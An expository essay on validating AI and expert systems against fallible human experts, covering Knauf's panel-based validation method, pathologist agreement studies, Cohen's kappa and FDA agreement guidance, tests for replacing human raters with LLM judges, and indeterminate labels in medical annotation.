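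The scoring can also penalise experts for changing their minds, even when they are right to do so. Suppose expert 1 sees answer B during the rating, realises that it is better, and confidently marks A as incorrect and B as correct. Expert 1 now judges the case perfectly, but has rejected their own answer, so they lose the points for consistency and their competence falls from 0.83 to 0.67. The paper itself describes finding a solution and judging one as totally different jobs. The weight is supposed to reflect how well an expert judges the system's answer, but half of it (consistency and the rating by others) depends on how the expert's own answer fared.

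The 2002 version of the method also uses the scores to repair the system, which makes the panel's mistakes more serious. Knauf and colleagues call a rule "guilty" if the experts gave another answer better marks than the one the rule produced. If the same alternative wins on every case that used the rule, it replaces the rule's conclusion. In the worked example, A scores 0.71 and B scores 0.29. If this were the only case that used the rule, the repair would replace a correct conclusion with a wrong one.

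### In defence of the design

Some of these objections matter less than they seem to. When all the experts are sure, stand by their own answers and accept only one of two answers, their competences all lie between 0.67 and 1. It follows that the weighting changes the score on a case by at most 0.05, always in the majority's favour, whatever the size of the panel. The choice between 1/6 and 1/3 therefore matters much less than leaving out unsure ratings, which raised the score from 0.29 to 1 in the example above.

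The rating step is the best part of the procedure because it shows experts what the others proposed, so they can approve of answers they didn't think of themselves. When expert 1 changes their mind about B, expert 3's competence rises to 0.83, expert 2's falls to 0.67, and the system's score rises from 0.29 to 0.69. An expert can also rate several answers to one case as correct, so the system can choose a less popular treatment without losing marks, provided the experts recognise that it is acceptable.

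Anonymity makes such a change of mind easier, since nobody has to concede a point to a rival or to a machine. Knauf and colleagues mention that experts differ in their self-image and in their bias for or against automation. An expert who doesn't know who wrote each answer can't mark down everything the computer wrote, but might still recognize a program by its distinctive style. Yu and colleagues used a standard format to prevent this.

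Estimating competence separately for each case also makes sense. A heart specialist may be the best judge of one patient and the worst judge of the next, so a single weight would be wrong for at least one of them. Recording whether experts approve of their own answers without knowing whose they are also seems worthwhile, because it can reveal carelessness that they wouldn't report. Evaluators could keep these ideas but derive the weights differently, for example from experts' scores on questions with known answers or from a statistical model of their errors.

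Finally, the procedure records who said what about each case. An evaluator who sees a score of 0.29 can look up the case, find that one confident expert disagreed with two others, and investigate. For this purpose, the score only needs to be low enough for somebody to notice, even if it isn't accurate. Inaccurate scores become a problem when people use the global mean and its threshold without looking at the cases.

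### A test with planted errors

In 2002 Knauf and colleagues reported trying part of the method on Ornithologist, a program that identifies birds. It had 71 rules, could recognise 65 kinds of bird, and used up to 14 inputs, such as the bird's length. The inputs could be combined in about 35 billion ways, far too many to test.

The method therefore derives test cases from the program's own rules. It looks for critical values, at which the conclusion changes. For example, if a rule applies to birds longer than a certain length, the method picks lengths at, slightly below and slightly above that limit. It then removes cases that test nothing new. This left 317 cases for Ornithologist.

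The researchers then planted 36 errors in the program and ran the cases on both the altered and the original versions. An error counted as found if the two versions gave different answers on a case that used the altered rule. The cases exposed 26 of the 36 errors, or 72%. According to Knauf and colleagues, minor adjustments to how the method generates cases would have exposed nine more. Exposing the last error required adding 1,063 cases for which the program should reach no conclusion, which raised the total to 1,380. These improvements are plausible, but the researchers designed them knowing which errors the cases had missed, so a fair test would need a new set of errors.

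The trial used no human experts. The researchers defined the original program as valid and used it as the expert (E = R), so the expert answers contained no errors, uncertainty or disagreement. Every difference between the two versions was therefore a real error in the altered one. Human experts might have missed some of the 26 errors by making the same mistakes, and they would probably have marked some correct answers as wrong. The trial tested the choice of cases but not the handling of fallible experts, because nobody rated anonymous answers or estimated anyone's competence.

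Cases derived from a program's rules are good for finding mistakes in those rules but less suited to finding missing rules. If the builders of Ornithologist had overlooked that leg colour separates two species, there would be no critical value for leg colour and no case would test it.

Knauf and colleagues estimated how much time the complete procedure would take with a panel of three experts. They assumed that evaluators could discard three quarters of the 1,380 cases as less important, leaving 345. At five minutes each, an expert would need just under 29 hours to answer them. Each case would have four answers, so each expert would also have 1,380 answers to rate, which would take 23 hours at one minute each. Rounded up generously, the total is two working weeks per expert.

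| Item | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three experts answer 345 cases | 3 weeks | $12,000 |
| Three experts rate 1,380 answers each | 3 weeks | $12,000 |
| Staff run the system, manage the cases and compile the results | 3 days | $1,800 |
| Total | | $25,800 |

The experts account for 93% of the total, which excludes developing the software tools. The researchers consider their figures conservative, which may be true for birds. But a specialist could hardly work out the treatment for a patient with suspected tuberculous meningitis in five minutes and judge each alternative in one. At an hour per case, an expert would need almost nine working weeks to work through 345 cases before rating any alternatives.

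### Stored judgements and software experts

Because experts are expensive, the same research group tried to reuse the experts' past work, using the database of best-rated answers and the software models of absent experts that it had proposed in 2004. With the database, experts don't have to solve a stored case again, though they sometimes still have to rate its answer. A model repeats what its expert last said about a case, and uses a similar colleague's answer only if the expert has never seen the case.

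Knauf, Tsuruta and Gonzalez (2005), in *Towards Modeling Human Expertise*, tested both on choosing a wine to go with a dinner. They picked an amusing subject because they had no money to pay experts. The system under test had 45 rules and chose among 24 kinds of wine, given the main course, how it was prepared, and whether the style was Asian or Western. Three experts worked through four sessions of 28 cases each, drawn from a set of 42, so many cases recurred. In each session after the first, the model of one expert joined the panel, and the real expert answered separately for comparison.

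| Session | Expert | Model gave the same answer | Model gave the same rating | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 of 14 | 24 of 49 | 43% |
| 3 | 2 | 17 of 28 | 61 of 98 | 62% |
| 4 | 3 | 8 of 28 | 82 of 122 | 60% |

The researchers had hoped that the models would improve from session to session, and thought they had almost achieved this. But each session tested the model of a different expert, so the rise from 43% to about 60% may only mean that expert 1 was harder to predict. The ratings were also a choice between correct and incorrect, so random guessing would match the expert about half the time, and the model of expert 1 did no better. Even in the last session, the model of expert 3 chose a different wine from the real expert in 20 of 28 cases.

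A design flaw caused some of this. If an expert had last answered a case with one wine, the model of that expert would rate every other wine as incorrect, even though the expert might have been happy with several. The researchers later separated the two tasks, so that models would predict answers only from past answers and ratings only from past ratings.

The rest was due to the experts. The models mostly relied on each expert's earlier answers to the same cases, and all three experts changed their answers on a remarkable number of cases. Knauf, Tsuruta and Gonzalez (2005) report in *Towards Reducing Human Involvement in Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that the sessions took place within several days. They suggest that knowledge of the subject changes over time, but the right wine for grilled pork surely doesn't change in a week. They also suggest, more convincingly, that the experts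 interpreted the cases differently on different occasions, and that the best choice depended on details the three inputs left out. If so, many of the changes weren't errors, and even a perfect record of an expert's last answers would have predicted the next ones poorly.

In the second session, the database contributed one answer that neither the panel nor the system had given. It contributed two such answers in the third session and 24 in the fourth. None of the first three won the best rating for its case, but two of the 24 did. Knauf and colleagues call those two more valid than the current panel's own answers. It would be safer to say that the panel preferred them, since nobody had an independent standard for the wines. The two answers show that a panel can overlook an answer that it prefers once somebody suggests it. But the experts had to rate 24 additional answers to gain two, even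 though the scheme was meant to save them time.

The researchers also expected each session to add fewer new best-rated answers to the database. Instead, the share of repeated cases that received one rose from 7 of 14 to 16 of 28 and then 17 of 28. Some of these changes may have occurred because a model replaced a different expert on the panel each time. But an evaluator who relied only on the stored answers would have used a standard that the next panel was likely to revise.

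The 2004 proposal also uses the records to choose future panels according to the experts' past competence scores. Knauf and colleagues advise caution because the data may be incomplete or unrepresentative and because ranking people has social consequences. Another reason for caution is that the scores favour experts who are confident and agree with their colleagues, so repeated selection could produce a panel of confident people who think alike. Jantke and colleagues recommend the opposite, a mixed panel.

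Even a stable database would seldom have been useful outside a small experiment, because the same case rarely comes up twice. Knauf and Tsuruta (2006), in *A Case–Based Approach to Explore Validation Experience*, acknowledge that neither the database nor the models could respond to a case no expert had seen before. They propose looking up the seven most similar stored cases and taking a vote among them, in which a case at twice the distance has a quarter of the weight. More recent judgements also count as closer.

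They had not yet tested this when they published it, and it may not combine well with how the method chooses test cases. The method deliberately picks cases on either side of the points where the correct conclusion is supposed to change. Two birds on either side of such a point can differ by only a fraction of an inch, so they are close neighbours in the database, but they belong to different species if the rule is right.

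## What agreement with experts shows

The experts who chose wines for Knauf and colleagues changed many of their answers within days. Such inconsistency would do more harm in pathology, where a diagnosis made from tissue under a microscope can decide whether a patient has surgery. Researchers have measured how often pathologists agree with one another and with their own earlier diagnoses.

### Pathologists reading the same slides

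In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) had 115 pathologists from eight US states each diagnose 60 breast biopsies from a set of 240, with one slide per case. The diagnoses fell into four categories, in increasing order of seriousness: benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer. Three internationally known specialists set the reference standard. They read every slide independently, then discussed the ones they disagreed on.

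| Panel's diagnosis | Pathologists gave the same diagnosis | A more serious one | A less serious one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |

The pathologists matched the panel on 75.3% of 6,900 readings. Of the 27 who read one slide that the panel had called atypia, 13 agreed. Nine called it benign, which would have reassured the woman, and five called it DCIS, which might have led to surgery or radiation.

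The specialists on the panel also disagreed. Before their discussions, all three gave the same diagnosis on 180 of the 240 slides. Their individual first readings matched the final consensus 90.3% of the time overall and 80% for atypia. A specialist who had not helped form that consensus would probably have matched it less often.

Agreement looks better in everyday practice than in the test set, because the researchers deliberately included many cases of atypia and DCIS in the test. The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides* gives a follow-up estimate that a reference panel would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses in practice. But it would confirm only about 38% of atypia diagnoses, compared with 74% in the test set (990 of 1,336). Benign biopsies are much more common in practice, so even if pathologists mistake only a small share of them for atypia, these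 mistakes can outnumber the real cases.

In *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), pathologists from eight US states read 60 breast slides twice, at least nine months apart. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, a later paper on a new imaging method, appears to cite the results but gives the interval as six months. The pathologists repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of DCIS and 53% of atypia. These figures are close to the rates at which other pathologists matched the specialist panel, which were 96%, 84% and 48%. So a pathologist who rereads a case of atypia may disagree with their first reading almost as often as with a panel of specialists.

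Experts can be much more consistent than this. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists judged on two successive days whether the share of tumour cells carrying the protein PD-L1 reached a cutoff. They gave the same answer on both days 95.9% of the time for a 1% cutoff and 91.4% for a 50% cutoff. They were taking a training course, had only two possible answers, and repeated the judgement after a day instead of nine months.

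### Cohen's kappa

Two raters will agree on some cases by chance, and more often if both prefer the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each rater's answers were shuffled randomly across the cases.

Suppose two raters each call 95% of cases negative at random, without looking at them. They both say "negative" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of cases and both say "positive" on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%. That agreement is high, but it is no more than chance would produce (p_e = 0.905), so kappa is 0.

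Correcting for chance also brings the results for the two protein-score cutoffs closer together. With the 1% cutoff, the pathologists called about four fifths of the samples positive, so chance alone would have produced 68% agreement. With the 50% cutoff, their answers were split almost evenly, and chance would have produced 51%. Actual agreement was 95.9% at the 1% cutoff and 91.4% at the 50% cutoff, and the corresponding kappas are 0.87 and 0.83.

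Kappa is hard to interpret when one answer is rare. The FDA gives an invented example in which 220 people, 51 of whom have the disease, take both a new test and an older one. The FDA then quadruples the number of healthy people and leaves everything else the same. The table below adds the kappas and a third row, both calculated from the same counts. Positive percent agreement is the share of people positive on the older test who are also positive on the new one.

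| Prevalence | Overall agreement | Positive percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 95.9% | 90.9% | 0.87 |
| 7% | 97.5% | 76.8% | 0.81 |
| 1% | 98.1% | 43% | 0.58 |

Neither test's accuracy on sick or healthy people changes, yet overall agreement rises while kappa falls. The low kappa in the last row is correct, because at that prevalence the new test is negative for most people who test positive on the older one. But it doesn't show that these tests are worse than a pair with a kappa of 0.8 in a clinic where the disease is common, because kappas from groups with different prevalences can't be compared directly.

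For this reason, among others, the FDA discourages investigators from relying on overall agreement or kappa alone. In another of its examples, two new tests each agree with an older one on 552 of 572 people, or 96.5%. The first finds 40 of the older test's 59 positives and the second finds 40 of 41, a difference that overall agreement does not show.

### "They agree, so they are right"

Suppose two raters answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 80% of the time. When they agree, their answer is more likely to be right if they tend to make mistakes on different cases.

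| Each rater's mistakes that the other shares | Cases on which they agree | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 68% | 94% |
| 50% | 80% | 87.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 80% |

In this table, the raters agree more often as their agreed answers become less reliable. Even if their errors were independent, 69% of their agreed answers would be wrong on a difficult group of cases where each rater was right only 40% of the time. We can therefore infer correctness from agreement if the raters are usually right on the kind of case in question and seldom share their errors, but their agreement doesn't show that either condition is met.

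Some investigators use a method called discrepant resolution, in which they assume that a new test and an older one are right whenever they agree. They apply a reference standard only to the people on whom the tests disagree, and correct the older test's results accordingly. In the FDA's example, the tests disagree on nine people and agree on 211, but both are wrong about seven of the 211, including six sick people whom both miss. After discrepant resolution, the new test appears to find 45 of 46 sick people, a sensitivity of 98%, when it actually finds 44 of 51, or 86%.

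The FDA advises against this and points out that the correction can never lower the agreement. Even settling the nine disagreements by coin toss would raise it.

### "They disagree, so there is no right answer"

This inference holds only if experts who had all the relevant information and made no slips would still give different answers. Disagreement alone doesn't show that they would, because experts can also disagree when one of them overlooks something.

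One of the invasive cancers in the breast study was mostly DCIS, with a tiny spot where the cells had broken through the duct wall. Two of the three specialists missed the spot at first, but the panel confirmed it at its meeting. The specialists had disagreed seriously, two to one against invasive cancer, about a slide that apparently had a right answer.

The inference is more plausible for atypia. Tissue varies continuously from benign to malignant, and pathologists have to divide that range into categories, so either diagnosis may be reasonable for some borderline slides. Having the same pathologist reread a slide doesn't show whether it is borderline, because a changed diagnosis could also be a mistake. It would be more informative to give the disagreeing pathologists more slides and special stains. Each had a single slide, whereas in practice they usually review several and can order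 stains. If they then agreed and could point to features in the tissue that explained why, some of them had probably missed something the first time. If they still disagreed about where atypia begins, the more likely cause would be the category itself.

Following the patients could also help show which diagnoses were better. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that the panel's classifications predict patients' outcomes more accurately than those of the 115 pathologists. The results changed little when they replaced the panel's diagnosis with the pathologists' most common one on 17 slides where the two differed and the panel had initially been split. The 48% for atypia therefore measures agreement, and nobody knows how much of the other 52% is the pathologists' error.

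### What "percent agreement" leaves open

The FDA's term "percent agreement" keeps readers from mistaking agreement for accuracy. The FDA says investigators who use it should also report the full table of counts, confidence intervals and a description of the comparison method. They can't report how often a positive result means disease, because they don't know who has the disease.

Whether a result is called "sensitivity" or "positive percent agreement" depends on whether the comparison method is accepted as a reference standard, not on how often that method is wrong. Two studies with the same counts and the same expert mistakes can therefore use different terms.

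According to the FDA, when a new test agrees poorly with the test it is compared with, no statistical method can determine from that alone whether the new test is inaccurate or the better of the two.

### Agreement with the next expert as the target

Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, makes agreement the declared target. The quantity to estimate is the probability that the system gives the same answer as a qualified expert whom nobody has consulted yet:

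θ = P(A = Y),

where A is the system's answer to a case and Y is the future expert's. Nobody has to combine the experts' answers into a consensus, and their differences become part of the uncertainty about θ. A practical advantage is that Y, unlike the correct answer, is something researchers can eventually observe by recruiting another expert.

Olayinka applied this to 1,144 locations in images of breast-cancer tissue from five patients. An AI system had detected a cell nucleus at 593 of them and none at the other 551. Five readers had labelled the images, first unaided and later with suggestions from a different program. In both conditions, the system matched about 54.7% of the readings.

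This steady average concealed many changes. For 5,188 pairs of a reader and a location, labels existed from both conditions. In 1,018 of these pairs (19.6%), the reader went from matching the system to not matching it, or the reverse. The reader matched only with suggestions in 515 pairs and only without them in 503, so the changes almost cancelled out. A developer who saw only the averages might think that the suggestions had made no difference to anyone's labels. (They may not have caused the changes, because the unaided labelling always came first and the readers gained experience.)

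The 54.7% agreement is also only slightly better than chance. The readers marked a nucleus at more than four fifths of the locations, while the system detected one at about half. The readers therefore agreed with the system on about 86% of readings where it detected a nucleus and about 20% of those where it didn't. Random answers in the same proportions would have agreed about 52% of the time, so kappa is only 0.06 or 0.07.

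To extend the result from the five readers to a new reader, Olayinka needed assumptions about how much readers vary and whether the same nuclei are easy for both the readers and the system to detect. A model of the readers alone gave an estimate of 0.53 for θ, and a model in which the readers and the system shared a pattern of easy and hard nuclei gave 0.58. The second estimate ranged from 0.50 to 0.65 when one patient at a time was left out. The first ranged from 0.41 to 0.64 under different amounts of additional association between the system and the readers. The first model's own 95% interval was only 0.52 to 0.53, so reporting that model alone would have greatly understated the uncertainty.

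The difference between the two conditions was more stable and stayed within about one percentage point of zero. This suggests that such data can support a comparison better than an absolute figure. But in simulations where the link between the system and the readers differed between the conditions, both models' estimates of the difference were off by more than two percentage points, and their intervals never contained the true value.

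Olayinka limits the result to these images and to readers like the original five, and doesn't claim that either the readers or the system were correct. A hospital could use such a figure to predict how often a second reader would dispute the system's output, but not to tell a patient how likely the output is to be right. The figure also depends on who counts as "qualified", and a developer could raise it by teaching the system a mistake that most experts make.

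### Whether a model can replace a human rater

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, for example to grade other models' answers. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a way to decide whether this is justified. It requires at least three human raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items that they have all rated:

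1. Set one rater aside. For each item, count how many of the remaining raters gave the same answer as this rater, and how many gave the same answer as the model.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the rater, and the share on which the rater did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. The model beats the rater if its share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the lower cost of using a model.
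4. Repeat this for every rater. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Within the single task of rating images of skin lesions, the models passed on colour features but struggled with shape features, such as an irregular border.

Whether a model passes depends heavily on ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for casual online workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts. When they tested four models with different values, all four failed on nearly every dataset with ε below 0.05 and passed on nearly every one with ε above 0.3. Passing therefore means that the model is good enough given how much worse than a human the researchers will accept. The suggested value is most lenient for expert tasks, where mistakes may do the most harm,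 so researchers may choose a stricter one.

The test rewards agreement with the other raters even when they are wrong. Averaging the model's shares from step 2 gives a score for comparing models. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always gives the majority's answer scores a perfect 1. In the earlier example with three experts and four questions, the poor system also scores 1, though only one of its four answers is correct. The good system answers all four correctly but scores 0.75, because it disagrees with the experts on the question that all three get wrong.

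A model can also pass because the human raters are bad. Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could deliberately choose weak raters, and they ask researchers to report how well the raters agree with one another. This would expose careless raters who answer inconsistently, but not raters who consistently make the same mistake.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to cases where different people rate different items. They replace one human answer per item with the model's and check whether agreement within the group falls. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle more than two raters and missing answers. By default, disagreement (1 minus alpha) may grow by at most a tenth, so with three raters per item, an alpha of 0.80 may fall to 0.78 and one of 0.30 to 0.23.

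Eighteen models tested on 20 datasets passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 if each used its best prompt. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where alpha among the human raters is at least 0.2, because below that the raters have too little agreement for a model to preserve.

Both tests compare the model with one human rater at a time, but researchers usually want it to replace all of them. Combining several people's answers partly cancels out their mistakes, whereas a single model's mistakes remain in the labels. A model that performed like the average pathologist in the study by Elmore and colleagues might well pass both tests and still differ from the panel on a quarter of the slides.

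## Vague categories and questions with several acceptable answers

When pathologists disagree about a slide because one of them made a mistake, an evaluator would want to correct the mistake. But if the slide is borderline, there may be nothing to correct, and marking a system down for either diagnosis may be unfair.

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses this problem in programs that identify plasma cells, a kind of white blood cell, in images of bone marrow. The World Health Organization's 2022 criteria for diagnosing multiple myeloma, a cancer of these cells, require at least 10% clonal plasma cells (cells descended from a single abnormal one). Applying this threshold requires deciding which cells to count, but plasma cells range continuously from normal to highly abnormal.

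### Five reasons for two different answers

Suppose two haematologists, specialists in blood diseases, look at the same marrow sample and write down different answers. There are at least five possible explanations:

1. A slip: one of them recognised a plasma cell but clicked on the wrong label.
2. Lack of knowledge: one of them has never seen the plasmablastic variant, which is most common in high-grade disease, and takes it for another kind of cell.
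3. A borderline case: the cell is partway between a precursor B-cell and a plasma cell, and nothing about it settles which it is.
4. Several acceptable answers: the form asks what to do about a sample that is hard to read. One asks for a second sample and the other for a colleague's opinion, and both are reasonable.
5. Different standards: both see the same features, but one trained at a hospital that counts certain immature forms as plasma cells and the other at a hospital that doesn't.

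Different standards can change a diagnosis. Suppose the sample has 500 cells, of which 44 are clearly plasma cells and 12 are the immature forms. The haematologist who excludes the immature forms gets 8.8%, and the one who includes them gets 11.2%. They agree about what every cell looks like, but only the second finds enough for myeloma. The 10% threshold is precise, but the result still depends on whether immature forms count, which the rule leaves unclear.

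All five look the same in a table of labels, so an evaluator has to go back to the experts to tell them apart. The experts would probably react as follows.

| Source of the difference | The same expert, asked again | The expert, after hearing the other's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Corrects the answer | Corrects the answer |
| Lack of knowledge | Repeats the answer | Corrects it, having learned something |
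| Borderline case | May go either way | May still go either way, or call the case borderline |
| Several acceptable answers | May give either | Accepts both |
| Different standards | Repeats the answer | Keeps it, unless they settle on one standard |

The "sure" and "unsure" ratings of the 1997 panel test cannot replace this, because an expert can be sure that a cell is borderline.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people disagree about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and they also contradict themselves. A changed answer could mean a slip or a borderline case, as it could with the pathologists who reread their slides.

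Some cases are borderline only because nobody has looked closely enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy whom onlookers can't classify as obese or not, though calculating his body mass index might settle the question. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible inquiry would settle it. Similarly, a special stain might show how to classify a cell that looks borderline in a photograph.

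Sometimes the question itself is at fault. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous instructions, which lack the context needed to tell what the speaker meant, from vague instructions, which rely on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". Ambiguity is easier to fix, because a speaker can explain that by "child" they meant somebody's offspring and not a young person. A speaker who tries to remove vagueness by declaring that "child" means anyone under 18 has replaced the ordinary concept with a new one. Evaluators may do this too, as long as they remember that this changes the target behaviour, R.

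### Whether a borderline case has two right answers

The philosophers Crispin Wright and Stewart Shapiro hold that one competent speaker can classify a borderline case as positive and another as negative without either being at fault. If they are right, both labels are acceptable answers and belong to R, so a program should get full marks for either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument against this. A professor who writes "judgment" has no reason to stop on learning that "judgement" is also correct, but a haematologist who calls something a plasma cell and then learns that it is a borderline case has a reason to withdraw the claim. On this view, neither label belongs to R, and the right answer is "borderline" or "I can't tell".

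A program that gives 52% to "plasma cell" and 48% to "precursor B-cell", then reports only "plasma cell", is acceptable under the first view but not the second. Gitau thinks such a program should report its uncertainty or leave the cell to an expert, which fits the second view. That seems right when a patient's chemotherapy may depend on the answer. For a low-stakes task such as sorting photographs, always reporting only one label may do no harm.

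Gitau also writes that when two haematologists disagree about a cell, neither is "simply wrong", because they apply slightly different versions of a standard that nobody has fully written down. This is true when their standards differ, and perhaps when the cell is borderline, but if they disagree because one of them made a slip or didn't know something, that one is wrong.

Combining the experts' labels by majority vote hides their disagreement. If two of three haematologists call a cell a plasma cell, the final label doesn't show that the third disagreed. Gitau recommends soft labels, which would record the cell as, say, two thirds plasma cell. A soft label preserves the disagreement but not the reason for it, since one expert's mistake on a clear cell would produce the same label as disagreement over an ambiguous one.

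### What a forced choice conceals

Soft labels lose more information if each expert had to choose a single answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study this problem in the ratings that developers use to test language models used as judges. They define a rater's response set as the set of answers the rater finds reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, it can be {Yes}, {No} or {Yes, No}.

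They describe in three steps how a group's opinions on one item become votes:

1. The list θ* gives the share of raters with each response set, meaning the answers they would consistently endorse if they worked carefully.
2. Errors disturb these sets, for example when a rater overlooks a reasonable answer. The table E gives the probability that a rater who would endorse one set on careful reflection reports another. The reported shares are Eθ*.
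3. Raters must then pick one answer. The table F gives the probability that a rater with a certain response set picks each answer.

The resulting shares of votes, O, are

O = F(Eθ*).

Suppose the question is whether a comment is toxic. Of the raters, 20% accept only Yes, 20% accept only No, and 60% accept both. Nobody makes an error, and everyone who accepts both answers says No. The votes are

- Yes: (1 × 0.2) + (0 × 0.2) + (0 × 0.6) = 0.2
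- No: (0 × 0.2) + (1 × 0.2) + (1 × 0.6) = 0.8

In a second group, 20% accept only Yes and 80% accept only No. This group also votes 20% Yes and 80% No, but only 20% of it would accept Yes, compared with 80% of the first group. If a website hides comments that at least half of its raters could reasonably call toxic, it should hide this one if its raters are like the first group and leave it up if they are like the second.

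Adding raters wouldn't reveal the response sets. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even when raters make no errors, their votes reveal these sets only if the task is fully specified, so that each rater finds exactly one option reasonable.

Errors make the votes still harder to interpret. If one in six of the first group's undecided raters overlooks No and reports only Yes, the votes change to 30% Yes and 70% No. A group without errors or undecided members would vote the same way if 30% accepted only Yes and 70% accepted only No. The model also assumes that all raters with the same considered opinion are equally likely to make a given error on an item, which is unrealistic for a panel that mixes trainees and specialists.

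An evaluator who relies on the votes may choose the wrong judge. Suppose two automated judges answer the toxicity question many times, and the human raters are the first group above.

| | Accepts only Yes | Accepts only No | Accepts both | Says, if undecided | Votes for Yes | Finds Yes acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 20% | 20% | 60% | No | 20% | 80% |
| Judge 1 | 20% | 20% | 60% | Yes | 80% | 80% |
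| Judge 2 | 20% | 80% | 0% | – | 20% | 20% |

Judge 1 has the same opinions as the humans and differs only in the answer it gives when undecided. Judge 2 has different opinions but matches the humans' votes exactly, so comparing votes would favour Judge 2.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models as judges. For each of several measures of agreement with humans, they selected the judge that scored best and tried it on two practical jobs, filtering out undesirable outputs and estimating how common a property such as toxicity is. Judges selected by the standard measures, which are based on forced choices, did up to 31% worse than those selected by comparing response sets.

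The judges did differ in how they handled indecision. When they had to say whether a summary was fluent and gave the negative answer, the estimated probability that they also found the positive answer reasonable ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. (For the human raters in the example, it is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.)

The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to try different assumptions about the response sets behind them. The 31% is therefore a possible loss, not a typical one. When few of the simulated raters were undecided, the best forced-choice measure did almost as well as response sets, and on one task the judge selected using Cohen's kappa was also the best at estimating how common the property was.

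Their remedies take fairly little effort. Evaluators can add a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option, or let raters tick every answer they find reasonable. Evaluators who already have forced-choice ratings may only need to collect both kinds of rating on a small subset. In the experiment, 100 such pairs of ratings worked almost as well as complete response sets. The 1997 panel test already used part of this solution by letting its experts rate several answers to a case as correct.

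### A knee X-ray study scored twice

Indeterminate cases can also change the conclusion of an experiment about people. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis, a degenerative joint disease, in 50 knee X-rays. Each student did this twice, 28 days apart. In one session they worked alone. In the other they answered, saw a deliberately imperfect program's answer, and could then change their own. About half the students had the program's help in the first session.

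Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4, and grade 1 means the signs are doubtful. The researchers chose 25 images with grade 0 and 25 with grade 2 or higher from a public collection that already had grades, so each image had a definite label. The program was trained on other images from the collection and matched the labels on 35 of the 50.

A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the images without seeing the old labels, and discussed the ones they disagreed on. They judged nearly half of the images indeterminate.

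| Old label | Panel: no osteoarthritis | Panel: indeterminate | Panel: osteoarthritis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No osteoarthritis (25) | 6 | 14 | 5 |
| Osteoarthritis (25) | 0 | 9 | 16 |

Baltay and colleagues scored the same answers against both standards. In the next table, an odds ratio above 1 means the program's help raised the odds of a correct answer. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the help had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

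| Reference standard | Images | Correct without help | Correct with help | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old labels | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| Panel, indeterminate images excluded | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| Panel, indeterminate images count as negative | 50 | – | – | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| Panel, indeterminate images count as positive | 50 | – | – | 1.11 | 0.271 |

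The program clearly helped when judged by the old labels, but the benefit was no longer significant when judged by the panel's grades, however the researchers treated the indeterminate images.

The help may still have been useful. The odds ratio for the 27 determinate images isn't much lower than the original one, and its 95% interval, 0.93 to 1.45, includes the original estimate. Having fewer images also makes significance harder to reach. On the same 27 images, the old labels gave an odds ratio of 1.14, which wasn't significant either, so most of this change came from dropping images rather than from relabelling. Two other tests found a small benefit. In one of them, seeing the program's answer led students to correct 61 wrong answers and change 40 right answers to wrong ones (p = 0.046).

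The study does clearly show that most of the original gain came from images that the panel found indeterminate. By the old labels, seeing the program's answer led students to correct 184 answers and change 59 from right to wrong, a net gain of 125. The 23 indeterminate images accounted for 90 of those 125 answers, or 72%. On these images, the program mostly moved students towards the old label. This helped the students if the old labels were right, but if the images had no definite answer, they only learned to match the old labels.

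Whether the indeterminate images were counted as negative or positive also changed what kind of mistake the students seemed to make. Baltay and colleagues counted an answer as over-reliance when a student ended up agreeing with a wrong answer from the program. With the indeterminate images counted as negative, students accepted a false alarm in 247 of 354 such answers. With the same images counted as positive, they accepted a missed case of osteoarthritis in all 533. A developer might respond to the first result by making the program more cautious about reporting disease, and to the second by making it less cautious.

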